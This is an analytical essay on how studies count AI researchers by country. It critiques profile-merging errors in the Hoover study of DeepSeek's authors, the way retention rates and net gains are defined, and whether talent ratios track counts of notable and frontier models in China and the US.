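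Liang, DeepSeek's founder, has the best-documented career of the eight. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) also describes him as a Zhejiang graduate, and he has said that the team behind an earlier model, V2, were "all local". Zegart and Johnston report that he moved repeatedly between two countries, but the same pattern would appear if a profile combined people of the same name who were publishing in both.

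The eight American years in Zhenda Xie's record are tied to Optica, a scientific society for optics, so they would suit a physicist better than a language-model researcher with a Tsinghua doctorate. Zegart and Johnston describe seven people as having remained in the United States, including Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang. But Exovera (2025), a company that profiled DeepSeek, names both among DeepSeek's core technical staff.

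Daya Guo's British post may come from the third step of the method, mapping institutions to countries, rather than from a merger. Guo's doctorate was a joint programme with Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and the database could have assigned papers from that laboratory to Microsoft's British one.

None of this proves that the profiles are merged. Allen's list gives degrees, so it could leave out a year that a student with a doctorate from Peking University spent visiting Carnegie Mellon. Allen found that one member of his sample, Zijun Liu, had been a visiting student at Stanford, and he didn't count the visit as a degree. A visit could explain Zhu's record or Shao's, but it is a much weaker explanation for Xie's eight years or Ruoyu Zhang's supposed start in America.

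The eight cases might also be unrepresentative, because Zegart and Johnston chose which careers to mention. The Key Team, the 31 researchers who appear on all five papers, avoids that problem. Zegart and Johnston found that eight of its members had American affiliations, and all eight can be identified from the text: the first six people in the table, Bingxuan Wang, and Jiashi Li. According to hand-compiled sources, six of the eight were educated entirely in China. If the American ties of those six are all false, at most two of the 28 Key Team members with known affiliations have real ones.

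The 2025 work locations give a rough idea of the error rate for the whole group. Everyone in the study had recently written a paper for a Chinese company, yet the data place 30 of the 201 outside China, including one person in Panama and one in Poland. Some contributors had left DeepSeek by then, and a few may have gone abroad. But if most of the 30 are mistakes, more than a tenth of the profiles have the wrong location for 2025. A namesake's old affiliations would add errors for earlier years.

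Many of the American ties were also short, which suggests that some may come from papers by other people with the same name. Of the 49 people with American ties, 31 had them for a single year. One such paper is enough to create a one-year tie, but so is a real exchange visit.

### What the errors do to the conclusions

A merged profile can give a researcher a false foreign career, which wrongly removes them from the group that never left China. If the foreign affiliations of all eight people in the table are wrong, that group rises from 111 to 119, or 59 percent, and the group with American ties falls from 49 to 41. Further corrections of this kind would widen the gap. The study's main conclusion that DeepSeek's team is largely homegrown therefore looks safe and may be too cautious. Its other main conclusion, that America trained many of these researchers and lost them, is much weaker because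 it depends entirely on the 49 with American ties.

Zegart and Johnston also argued that the researchers were more experienced than press reports suggested, because they averaged 61 publications each. Liang had described his staff as recent graduates, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and a few people who had graduated some years earlier. An average of 61 would be remarkable for such a group. The median is 24, so a minority of very long records raises the average, and a profile that combines several people's publications will have a long record.

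Merging several people into one profile could also explain why the 49 researchers with American ties looked the most accomplished, averaging 101 publications compared with 61 for the whole group. Each extra person in a profile adds both papers and countries, so merging alone would make the most travelled researchers seem the most productive. Studying in America may also attract or produce stronger researchers.

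In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers and brought the number of authors to 356. Among the authors with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had only Chinese ones, and 80 people, or 30 percent, had American ties, up from 24 percent in the first study. Affiliations were missing for 85 people, or 24 percent of all authors, up from 10 percent. Depending on those 85 people's affiliations, the share of all authors who never left China could be from 41 to 65 percent.

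In the update, the Key Team, now defined as those on all seven papers, still had 31 members. These should be the same 31 people, since anyone on all seven papers must be on the first five. But 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations in 2025, and only 10 did in 2026. Four people are unlikely to have taken posts abroad in a year when they were still writing papers for DeepSeek, so changes in the database or in the matching are a better explanation. The update also gives the team's earlier median citation count as roughly 700, while the first study gave 501, so something about the team's records or membership was revised.

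Zegart and Johnston do not describe any test for merged profiles in the 2025 paper. They repeated its findings in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), and stated in the update that the findings still hold. They do not appear to have addressed the discrepancies with the biographies, and nobody seems to have published a critique that would have required them to.

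### Checks before publishing

The easiest check is to look for implausible careers. An analyst can list every institution in the data, as Zegart and Johnston did, and investigate the hospitals, drug companies and charities. A profile must contain someone else's work if its first paper appeared when the researcher was in primary school, and it probably does if it credits a third-year doctoral student with 60 papers. Authors whose given names appear only as initials need checking even if their profiles look plausible. One of the nine DeepSeek researchers with the longest American careers is "B. Zhang", and one of the four who had supposedly never studied or worked in China is "Y. Q. Wang".

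ORCID records are useful when researchers keep them up to date, but many people have none. OpenAlex estimates that the ORCID data it receives are right about 95 percent of the time, and found that errors spread when its software treated the data as certain. OpenAlex's *recent bugs in name disambiguation* explained in 2024 that an ORCID record shows which papers a person wrote, but not which of the listed authors that person is. The software then has to match names again, which can attach the identifier to the wrong co-author. In Augustyn's example, the identifier on the alloys researcher's profile belonged to a proteomics researcher. An ORCID taken from the researcher's own website or paper is therefore safer than one from the database under test.

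CVs are enough to trace most individual careers, and for AI researchers the career histories on OpenReview often work too. Searching is easier when the analyst has the name in Chinese characters, which Exovera gives for most of the DeepSeek staff it names. A search for 曾旺丁 will return far fewer people than one for "Wangding Zeng". When there is no CV, the analyst can read the affiliation on the paper. This can now be done in bulk, because COMET (2026), a project on research metadata, has extracted affiliations for all preprints on the main repository for AI papers up to December 2025.

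For a group as small as DeepSeek's authors, the best approach is to check everyone who seems to have been abroad, which would be 90 of the 201 people in the first study. The analyst should also look up a random sample of the other 111 to see whether split profiles hide any moves. If the sample has 30 people and none has foreign experience, the share of the 111 who do is unlikely to be above about 10 percent.

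Larger studies need to check a sample of both the apparent migrants and the apparent non-migrants. In the invented example, where 23.5 percent of researchers seem to have worked abroad, an analyst who looked up 200 of the apparent migrants would find that about 43 percent were real migrants, with a margin of error of 7 points. Multiplying 23.5 by 0.43 gives about 10 percent, the true share.

Two people should code the sample separately, without seeing what the database shows, and should be allowed to answer "don't know". In a study by She and colleagues, two annotators agreed at first on 70 of 80 pairs of papers and disagreed on four. For the other six, one annotator could not tell whether the two papers had the same author.

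## Measuring who stays and who leaves

After tracing the careers of a defined group, analysts usually calculate a country's retention rate, which is the share of the group's original members still working there at a later date.

Analysts can measure who stays and who leaves by following a cohort, listing people at one date and looking up the same people years later. They can also take a snapshot, sorting the authors at a single conference by the country of their first degree and recording where they work now. Most talent studies publish snapshots, which take less work because nobody has to find the same people again.

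Two snapshots contain mostly different people, so the retention rate can change without anyone moving. Suppose a conference has 100 China-educated authors, 34 of whom work in China. Six years later, the same 100 are still publishing from the same places, and another 100 China-educated authors who have never left China have joined them. Now 134 of the 200 work in China, and the retention rate has risen from 34 to 67 percent.

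### Three rates close to 90 percent

The table gives the main published rates with their denominators. Only the top row follows a cohort.

| Rate | People in the denominator | Number of people | Where they still work | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | China-educated, at US institutions in 2019 | 100 | US institutions | 2025 | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 88% | China-educated, with completed US graduate study | – | US | 2019 | MacroPolo |
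| 89% | US-educated | about 1,370 | US | 2025 | Carnegie Endowment |
| 34% | China-educated | about 180 | China | 2019 | MacroPolo |
| 57% | China-educated | about 1,460 | China | 2022 | Carnegie Endowment |
| 69% | China-educated | about 5,900 | China | 2025 | Carnegie Endowment |

The three American rates are nearly equal but describe different groups. The 89 percent rate covers people who earned their first degree in the United States, many of whom had no other country to return to. It leaves out the 2,300 authors who came to the United States after a first degree elsewhere, so it can't show how well the country keeps immigrants. The Carnegie Endowment compares it with 77 percent for South Korea, 69 percent for China and 60 percent for Europe.

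The 88 percent covers only people who had finished graduate school in the United States. MacroPolo found that another 10 percent had gone back to China. The 87 percent is for people who were already at American institutions in 2019 and were tracked for six years. If both rates applied to the same people, about 77 percent of those who finished an American graduate degree would still have been in the United States in 2025 (0.88 × 0.87). This estimate is rough because the group of 100 included students who had not yet chosen whether to stay.

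*The Economist* gives almost the same figures for China as the table: about a third in 2019, 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reported that roughly three-quarters of the China-educated authors at the 2018 conference worked outside China, which would put the rate for that year at about a quarter.

### Why both countries can be keeping their researchers

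China's rate can double while the United States keeps nearly everyone it has, because most of the change happens before graduate school. Let *g* be the share of China-educated authors who took a graduate degree abroad, and *r* the share of those who came back. If everyone who stayed in China for graduate school still works there, the share of the whole group working in China is

1 − *g* × (1 − *r*).

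*The Economist* puts *r* at 12 percent in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. For the formula to give 34 percent in 2019 and 68 percent in 2025, *g* must have fallen from 75 to 44 percent. That implies 56 percent stayed in China to study in 2025, close to the three-fifths the magazine found.

If only *g* had changed, the share working in China would have risen to 61 percent. If only *r* had changed, it would have risen to 46 percent. Fewer people going abroad therefore accounts for 22 to 27 points of the 34-point rise, depending on which change is calculated first, and more people returning accounts for the rest.

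The formula counts everyone who earned a doctorate in China as having stayed there. In Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an online analysis of Chinese AI researchers' OpenReview profiles, 79 percent of those with Chinese doctorates now work in China. If the formula used 79 percent in both years instead of 100, fewer people going abroad would account for between 23 and 31 of the 34 points, so the conclusion still holds.

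China-educated people working in the United States fell from 14.7 percent of the 2022 sample to about 12 percent of the 2025 sample, but this does not show that fewer are arriving. The conference accepted twice as many papers in 2025, so their number at the conference probably rose by more than half.

The rise in *r* from 12 to 28 percent is less certain because returnees at Chinese universities have stronger reasons to publish at NeurIPS than people who stayed at secretive American companies. If 20 of every 100 people trained abroad had returned, and they were 1.5 times as likely to publish there as those who stayed, returnees would make up 27 percent of the foreign-trained people at the conference.

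A snapshot can also understate how many people will return. Tech Buzz China found that people tend to return seven to ten years after their doctorates, and that recent cohorts are much larger than older ones, with 1,480 people in the 2025 cohort and 164 in the 2015 cohort. Suppose 30 percent of an older cohort has returned, and 5 percent of a recent cohort eight times as large. The snapshot would show a combined return rate of about 8 percent, even if the recent graduates eventually return at the same rate as the older ones.

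### The 100 researchers of 2019

Sheehan and Zhuang avoided these problems by finding all 100 China-educated authors who had been at American institutions in 2019. Of the 87 still at American institutions in 2025, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdocs. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries.

If the 100 are a random sample of such researchers, the true rate lies between about 79 and 92 percent. The range should be a little wider because some of them were co-authors with each other. The count uses the headquarters rule, so someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would still count as having stayed.

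The result provides little evidence about anyone who arrived after 2019. The researchers studied had all reached the United States before the pandemic, and many had the chance to settle before the political climate worsened.

A retention rate also gives every departure the same weight. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that one additional returnee at a typical institution is linked to a gain of roughly 17 percent in the citation-based quality of work by local scientists who had never collaborated with returnees. Strong institutions may attract more returnees, so the link doesn't prove that returnees caused the gain.

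Reports often count returnees without giving the size of the group they came from. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported that the number of scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and mentioned the 87 of 100 as a qualification. The two results don't conflict, because a loss of 1,409 people would be about 28% of a group of 5,000 but only 1.4% of a group of 100,000, and the number of Chinese scientists abroad also grew over those years. The count includes any ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation moves from overseas to China, not only those leaving the United States.

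### The net gain of 2,145

The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures are almost certainly not the number of researchers who moved to each country in 2025 minus the number who left, although the wording suggests that they are.

According to The Information, 34.2 percent of the sample worked in the United States and 13 percent had taken a first degree there. 凤凰网 gives the sample size as 10,280, so the difference of 21.2 points is a net gain of about 2,180 people. The published figure is 2,145, which matches a first-degree share of about 13.3 percent. For China, 40.6 percent worked there and 57.4 percent had taken a first degree there, a difference of −16.8 points. That is a net loss of 1,727 people, which differs from the published figure by two.

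So the net gain is the number of people the location rule assigns to a country, minus the number the first-degree rule assigns to it. The other published figures fit this reading:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the country | 3,514 | 4,174 |
| First degree in the country | 1,369 | 5,903 |
| Of these, still working there | about 1,220 (89%) | about 4,070 (69%) |
| Of these, now working elsewhere | about 150 | about 1,830 |
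| Work there after a first degree elsewhere | about 2,300 | about 100 |
| Net gain or loss | +2,145 | −1,729 |

The 2,300 people who moved to the United States may have done so at any time since graduating. In the invented sample of ten, the same method gives the United States a net gain of three, because nos. 4, 5 and 9 earned their first degrees elsewhere and now work in the United States. No. 4 could have arrived in 1995. No. 7, who moved from China before college, doesn't count as a gain.

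A country can have a large net gain of this kind while losing people every year. If 300 of the 2,300 left the United States next year and nobody replaced them, the calculated gain would still be about 1,845.

The number of people a country gains or loses also depends on the size of the sample. The method gives the United States a gain of about 830 in the 2022 sample of about 3,150 authors, and 2,145 in the sample from three years later. The number more than doubled, but it fell from 26% of the sample to 21%. China's loss fell from 19% to 17%.

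The Carnegie Endowment describes a 30 to 1 ratio between the United States and China as a balance of talent flows. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) accordingly reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". The ratio compares the number of China-educated researchers working in the United States with the number of US-educated researchers working in China, rather than moves between the two countries. The sample has about 1,270 researchers in the first group, which implies only about 42 in the second.

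In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, which implies about 460 China-educated people in the United States and 10 US-educated people in China. A count of 10 could easily vary from 5 to 18 by chance, which would put the ratio anywhere from about 25 to more than 90. The apparent fall from 46 to 30 could therefore be due to chance.

### Starting from the destination

The Hoover Institution's 2026 update on DeepSeek's authors concluded that the United States has a retention problem because "American institutions train researchers who leave". Its evidence was that 70.3 percent of the authors with international careers ended up in China, as did most of the 80 who had held an American affiliation.

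Everyone in that study had written a paper for a Chinese company, so it could not include a Chinese researcher who trained at Stanford and then joined Google. Suppose 1,000 people from China finish doctorates in the United States, and 870 stay, 100 go to China and 30 go elsewhere. A Beijing company hires 20 of the 100. A study of its staff would find that all 20 had left the United States, although the American retention rate was 87 percent. It would find the same if the rate had been 50 or 95 percent.

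This error is called sampling on the outcome, which here is the country where people ended up. It also undermines the update's finding that time spent in the United States did not predict whether someone stayed. Thirteen authors on the list had spent at least five years there and most had returned, but the list would omit anyone who had settled there permanently after five years.

The same reasoning applied to an American company would give an equally odd result for China. About 72 of the 483 GPT-5 contributors *The Economist* examined had a degree from a Chinese institution. Nearly all of them presumably worked outside China, so a study based on this list would put China's retention rate close to zero.

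A company's author list can show how many of its researchers trained in a country, if the career records are accurate. To measure retention, the analyst needs to start from a list of people who trained in that country, such as a university's graduates.

### Following American doctorates for 15 years

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* starts from such a list, with roughly 800,000 graduates. It traces them in four steps:

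1. Match each graduate to later papers under the same name. A model compares the dissertation with each paper, looking at their subjects, their citations and whether the graduate's supervisor was a co-author. In the test data, only about 6 percent of the possible matches for East Asian names were correct. After two rounds of filtering, 96.9 percent of the remaining matches for all names were.
2. Work out the country from the affiliation printed on each paper. The researchers did this themselves because they found that OpenAlex's labels favoured Western institutions and missed many foreign ones.
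3. Count a year as foreign if the graduate's papers with foreign affiliations outnumber those with American ones.
4. Record a move if there are at least two such years in a row, and date it from the start of the longest run.

The researchers then compared the results with the employment histories that tens of thousands of the graduates had entered in ORCID. Precision was 85.4 percent, so about one in seven people recorded as leaving had not left. Recall was 80.5 percent, so the method missed about one in five of those who had left. The two errors nearly cancel. If the method shows that 25 percent left, the true figure is about 26.5 percent (25 × 0.854 / 0.805), assuming the method works equally well for people without ORCID records.

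Stricter settings, which require four years in a row abroad and more certain matches, raise precision to 92.6 percent and lower recall to 66.9 percent. If the true share who left is 26.5 percent, the measured share would be 19 percent under these settings and 31 percent under the loosest ones.

Under the preferred definition, about 10 percent of the graduates had left after five years, 20 percent after 10 and 25 percent after 15. Among graduates whose dissertations related to AI, between 20 and 30 percent had left after 15 years. These people graduated between 2000 and 2009, long before the current demand for AI researchers.

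These rates cover American citizens as well as foreigners. The study puts the 15-year rate at about half the foreign share of graduates, so at most about half of the foreign graduates left, and the true share is lower because some Americans also emigrate. Few of the emigrants went to China. Among the 2015 to 2019 graduates, about half of those who left within five years went to Asia, and about 40 percent of those who went to East or South Asia chose China, so China received roughly a fifth of the emigrants, or 2 percent of all graduates.

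Several features of the method affect how well the rates apply to AI. It includes only graduates with at least five papers, because a shorter record can't show a move reliably. Someone who joins an American company and stops publishing may drop out of the denominator, which would make the share who leave look too high. A graduate who spends three years in Zurich and then comes back counts as having left, whereas a snapshot would count them as having stayed.

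A government survey could answer the same question, but the main American one contacts only about 10 percent of past doctoral graduates, and about 65 percent of those reply. People abroad are harder to reach, and the National Science Foundation has advised against using some editions to study migration. Each edition also records where people live at a single moment, so it can't give the 5-, 10- and 15-year rates for a single group.

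NSDPI concluded that American retention of top AI researchers has declined steadily since 2009. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* found that retention rates were stable for decades, but it covers all of science, and its 15-year figures stop with the 2009 graduates. Both could be right if AI researchers who graduated after 2009 have been leaving faster than other scientists.

### Departures since 2025

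The newest figures come from an annual survey by AIP, an American physics organisation, which asks new physics PhD graduates where they live in the winter after their degree. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that the share of non-citizens living abroad rose from 16 percent for the 2023–24 graduates to 29 percent for the next year's, the largest one-year increase in three decades of data. Among American citizens, the share rose from 5 to almost 12 percent in two years.

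The 29 percent is far higher than the 10 percent who leave within five years across all of science, but it is a share of non-citizens only. If non-citizens were 45 percent of the graduates, about 20 percent of the whole class would have been abroad that winter, which is still twice the five-year rate. Some of them may have taken short postdoctoral posts, though, and a method that requires two consecutive years abroad would not count a one-year stay as a move.

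Surveys of intentions show a similar change. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, found that the share of young scientists likely to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points in six months. Their respondents worked in biomedical laboratories, and people who say they expect to leave may not find a job abroad.

Daniel Gross, one of the four researchers behind the 15-year study, noted that the share of physicists leaving had come close to the 2025 level before. He estimated in *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) that it would take "another year or two of data" to know whether the change is lasting. AI has no equivalent annual survey, and researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers by May of that year, too early for the papers to reflect most departures among the 2024–25 graduating class.

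## Testing which rule tracks frontier model development

Many readers of talent counts expect the country with the most top researchers to go on to build the best AI models. If a rule for assigning researchers to countries is useful by this standard, the balance of researchers it gives between China and the United States should resemble the balance of models a few years later.

A simple version of the test divides the number of researchers a rule assigns to China by the number it assigns to the United States, then compares the result with the ratio of Chinese to American models. If the two ratios were equal, both countries would have the same number of models per researcher. The models should be counted at a later date than the researchers, because graduates have to join a company before they can help it train and release anything. Nobody knows the right delay, so it makes sense to try several.

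The ratios below are calculated directly from published counts, because two countries at three dates provide too little data to fit a statistical model.

### How a model gets a country

Most model counts come from a database kept by Epoch AI. According to its documentation, the database holds 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are "notable". A model needs to meet only one of these criteria to be notable: more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a training cost above $1 million (or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is higher), the best performance on a recognised task, historical importance, or a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that it matters as much as the others. GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, qualifies as the best at its task. A notable model can therefore be far from the frontier. The database labels only 138 models "frontier", those in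 the top five by training compute at release, which is narrower than the top ten Epoch AI has used elsewhere.

Counts built on this one database use different rules for assigning countries, and Google DeepMind is the clearest example of the differences. Its head office is in London, its parent company is in California, and its researchers work in both places.

| Count | Rule for assigning a country | Effect on Google DeepMind |
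|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, large-scale models | Developer's headquarters, or "Multinational" if developers come from different countries | Depends on whether the developer is recorded as Google or DeepMind |
| Epoch AI, capability scores to December 2025 | Every country associated with the developer | US and UK |
| Stanford HAI, notable models | Every country where an author's institution is based | Almost entirely US |
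| Our World in Data, large-scale models | Location of the authors' institutions | Can be both |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the headquarters rule may understate the work of people in countries that have produced few large models. The coding can also change between releases. Epoch AI's scores to December 2025 assign Gemini 3 Pro to both the United States and the United Kingdom, but a later table lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, under the United States alone. Our World in Data describes the rule for its *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* in two ways on the same page, as the location of the authors' primary organisation and as a tally in which a model can count for several countries.

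Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models for 2025, 30 Chinese, five South Korean, and one each from the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Under its stated rule, a model counts for a country if at least one author is at an institution based there. Google has 12 models, and Stanford HAI lists research from London-based DeepMind under Google, so Britain should have far more than one. The other American organisations in Stanford HAI's ranking of developers have only 40 models between them, so most of Google's 12 must be in the American total and missing from the British one.

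If Google's 12 models counted for both the United States and Britain, Britain would have as many as 13 and would overtake South Korea. The ratio of Chinese to American models would stay at 0.60. If they counted as multinational, the American total would fall to 38 and the ratio would rise to 0.79. Both calculations assume that all 12 came from DeepMind.

Joint models cause smaller problems, because each one counts once for the country but once for every organisation that developed it. The ten Chinese organisations in the same ranking have 33 models between them, three more than the national total. The difference probably comes from Z.ai's GLM models, which Epoch AI lists as jointly developed with Tsinghua University.

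### Why China's model count did not double

The published ratio of Chinese to American models appears to have risen quickly. According to a summary by Fudan University, earlier editions of the AI Index listed 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. The ratio was therefore 0.25 in 2023 and 0.38 in 2024, and it reached 0.60 in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled in a year.

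American and Chinese model releases almost certainly did not rise from 2024 to 2025. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition states that releases fell in every major area, so the current database must have more than 50 American models and more than 30 Chinese ones for 2024. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the earlier 2024 counts of 40 and 15 are out of date, and comparing them with the new counts mixes two versions of the data.

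The revised 2024 ratio can be estimated from Stanford HAI's chart of how developers released their models, which has 98 models for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Because the total fell by only three, neither country's count can have fallen by much unless small countries gained several models. The 2024 ratio was therefore probably also close to 0.6, and China's gain between 2024 and 2025 was probably small or nil.

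The revision raised China's 2024 count from 15 to at least 31, but may have raised the American count only from 40 to a little over 50. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. If Chinese models are more often in the slower group, the newest ratio of Chinese to American models will usually be too low. Revising the 2025 counts in the same proportions would give about 62 Chinese models and 64 American ones. The 2025 revision may not follow the same pattern, because some of the 2024 increase could come from a single search of Chinese sources.

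### The ratios

The table gives the number of Chinese researchers or models for each American one.

| Year | Researchers by first degree | Researchers by workplace | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.45 | 0.19 | – |
| 2022 | 2.3 | 0.59 | – |
| 2023 | – | – | 0.25 (as first printed) |
| 2024 | – | – | 0.38 (as first printed), probably about 0.6 now |
| 2025 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

The talent ratios for 2022 use the Carnegie Endowment's revised shares. MacroPolo's original figures give ratios of 2.6 by first degree and 0.67 by workplace.

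In every pairing, the workplace ratio is closer to the model ratio than the first-degree ratio is. The 2019 workplace ratio of 0.19 is a little below the 2023 model ratio, while the first-degree ratio is nearly six times the model ratio. With a delay of three years, the 2022 workplace ratio of 0.59 almost equals the 2025 model ratio of 0.60, while the first-degree ratio is nearly four times the model ratio. With no delay, the 2025 workplace ratio is double the model ratio, and the first-degree ratio is seven times the model ratio.

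The first-degree rule fails whatever the delay, because it has put China ahead since 2019, while the United States has led every count of notable models. The near-perfect match for workplace in 2022 is weaker evidence than it looks. The workplace ratio rose from 0.19 to 1.2 in six years, so some delay would make it match any model ratio in that range. A three-year delay looks good mainly because 2022 and 2025 happen to be the years with data. With a two-year delay, the 2022 workplace ratio would have been about 50% too high, since the model ratio for 2024 was 0.38 as first printed.

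The test also partly favours workplace by design, because model counts assign a model to the country of the organisation that made it, which is close to assigning its builders by employer. According to *The Economist*, about 35 percent of NeurIPS 2025 authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, and about the same share have an American one. If those shares applied to the builders of the 50 American models, and everyone behind the 30 Chinese models had studied in China, assigning models by first degree would credit China with 47.5 models and the United States with 17.5. The ratio of Chinese to American models would then be 2.7, much closer to the first-degree ratio of 2.3 for 2022 than to the workplace ratio of 0.59.

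The test shows that a ratio based on where researchers earned their first degrees is a poor guide to which country's companies will release more models, because many researchers educated in China build American models. It can't show that one rule measures talent better in general.

*Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) explains part of how this happens. It follows 1,757 graduates of top American doctoral programmes in AI, more than half of whom had a foreign first degree. Almost 30 percent of the sample came from low- and middle-income Asian countries, mostly India and China. The graduates with foreign first degrees were more likely than their US-educated classmates to join leading AI companies, after controlling for other differences. Internships were a common route into these companies, especially for the Asian graduates, because they let a company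 judge someone whose earlier credentials are hard to assess. Among people who had reached an American doctoral programme, a first degree in China made work on an American model more likely. The study compares individuals, so it does not test whether a country with more researchers goes on to produce more models.

### Other countries

Adding more countries should make the test stronger. *The Economist* counted NeurIPS 2025 papers by the country where the first author works, and Stanford HAI's model counts cover several of the same countries. Stanford HAI credits Europe with two models, which must be the British and French ones, so Germany and Switzerland have none.

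| Country | Papers by first author's workplace | Notable models, 2025 | Models per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | 30 | 1.4 |
| United States | 1,810 | 50 | 2.8 |
| South Korea | 244 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Britain | 230 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Germany | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 140 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Switzerland | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 103 | 1 | 1.0 |

The same three countries lead in both papers and models, which mildly supports counting researchers by workplace. South Korea has about as large a research community as Britain but five models to Britain's one. Four of those five could be from LG, whose research laboratory has four models in the ranking of developers.

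Every country below South Korea has one model or none, so a single release could reorder them. Britain's position depends on how Google DeepMind is counted. If Google's 12 models were added to its total, Britain would have 5.7 models per 100 papers, twice the American rate and the highest in the table.

The same coding determines how well the rules work for Europe as a whole. In 2019, 22 percent of leading researchers had studied in Europe and 14 percent worked for European institutions. Dividing by the American shares of 20 and 59 percent gives a Europe-to-US ratio of 1.1 by first degree and 0.24 by employer. Europe had two models to America's 50, a ratio of 0.04, so both rules greatly overestimated Europe's relative output. If Google's 12 models counted for Britain as well, the model ratio would be 0.28, close to the employer rule's 0.24. But the 14 percent excludes DeepMind's London researchers,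 while the 0.28 includes their models. The location rule allows a fairer comparison. Under it, Europe's share was probably nearer 17 percent and America's nearer 55, a ratio of 0.31, which is also close to 0.28. This match is only suggestive, because it rests on a rough estimate and one company.

### The strongest models

Notable models are a broad group, but most of the argument about talent concerns the few most capable systems. Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, though Epoch AI's data list Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score at the end of 2025, as both American and British. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

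More recent estimates are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at its release, but still behind the American frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. According to the headline of Ahmed's (2026) article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese models are up to nine months behind.

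Other reports suggest that the countries are nearly level. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) found that the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record.

A small percentage gap can correspond to a gap of several months, because the size of a percentage depends on where a scale starts. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145. The 9-point difference is about 6 percent of Gemini's score, but about 30 percent of the progress between GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro. A gap in months is easier to interpret, although it also depends on the choice of benchmarks.

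None of the models that have held the top position came from China, but every talent ratio predicts that some would. If each new leading model came from one of the two countries at random, in proportion to the researchers working there in 2022, China would have a 37 percent chance each time, and the chance of ten American models in a row would be about 1 percent. The assumption of random draws fails because a country that is consistently a few months behind will never hold the top position, even if its models are nearly as good and it releases just as many. The lag in months is therefore a better outcome for testing talent measures than a count of first places, because it can shrink gradually.

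### Compute, capital and secrecy

In 2025, more NeurIPS authors worked in China than in the United States, yet the strongest models were still American. The delay between gaining talent and producing better models could explain this, but so could differences in other inputs. Fry and Glennon identify skilled researchers, computing power, and large datasets as the critical inputs to frontier AI.

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself, for a ratio of 0.14. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. If the 10 percent excludes these chips, China's true share would be about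 15 percent, still far below the American share. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI also judges that smuggling is unlikely to close the gap with the largest American companies.

American companies have more money too. The Next Web reports private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a China-to-US ratio of 0.04. These figures leave out government money, which probably matters more in China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

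Adding compute to the test shows how little a single outcome can settle. Suppose the model ratio depends on a talent ratio *T* and a compute ratio *C* in this way:

model ratio = *T*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

The weight *a* is between 0 and 1, and a higher weight means talent matters more. With *C* at 0.14 and the 2025 workplace ratio of 1.2 as *T*, a weight of 0.68 gives a model ratio of 0.60, the ratio Stanford HAI counted. With the first-degree ratio of 4.4 as *T*, a weight of 0.42 also gives 0.60. Once compute is included, the rule that failed at every delay fits as well as the other one, because the weight can be chosen to make up for the difference between them.

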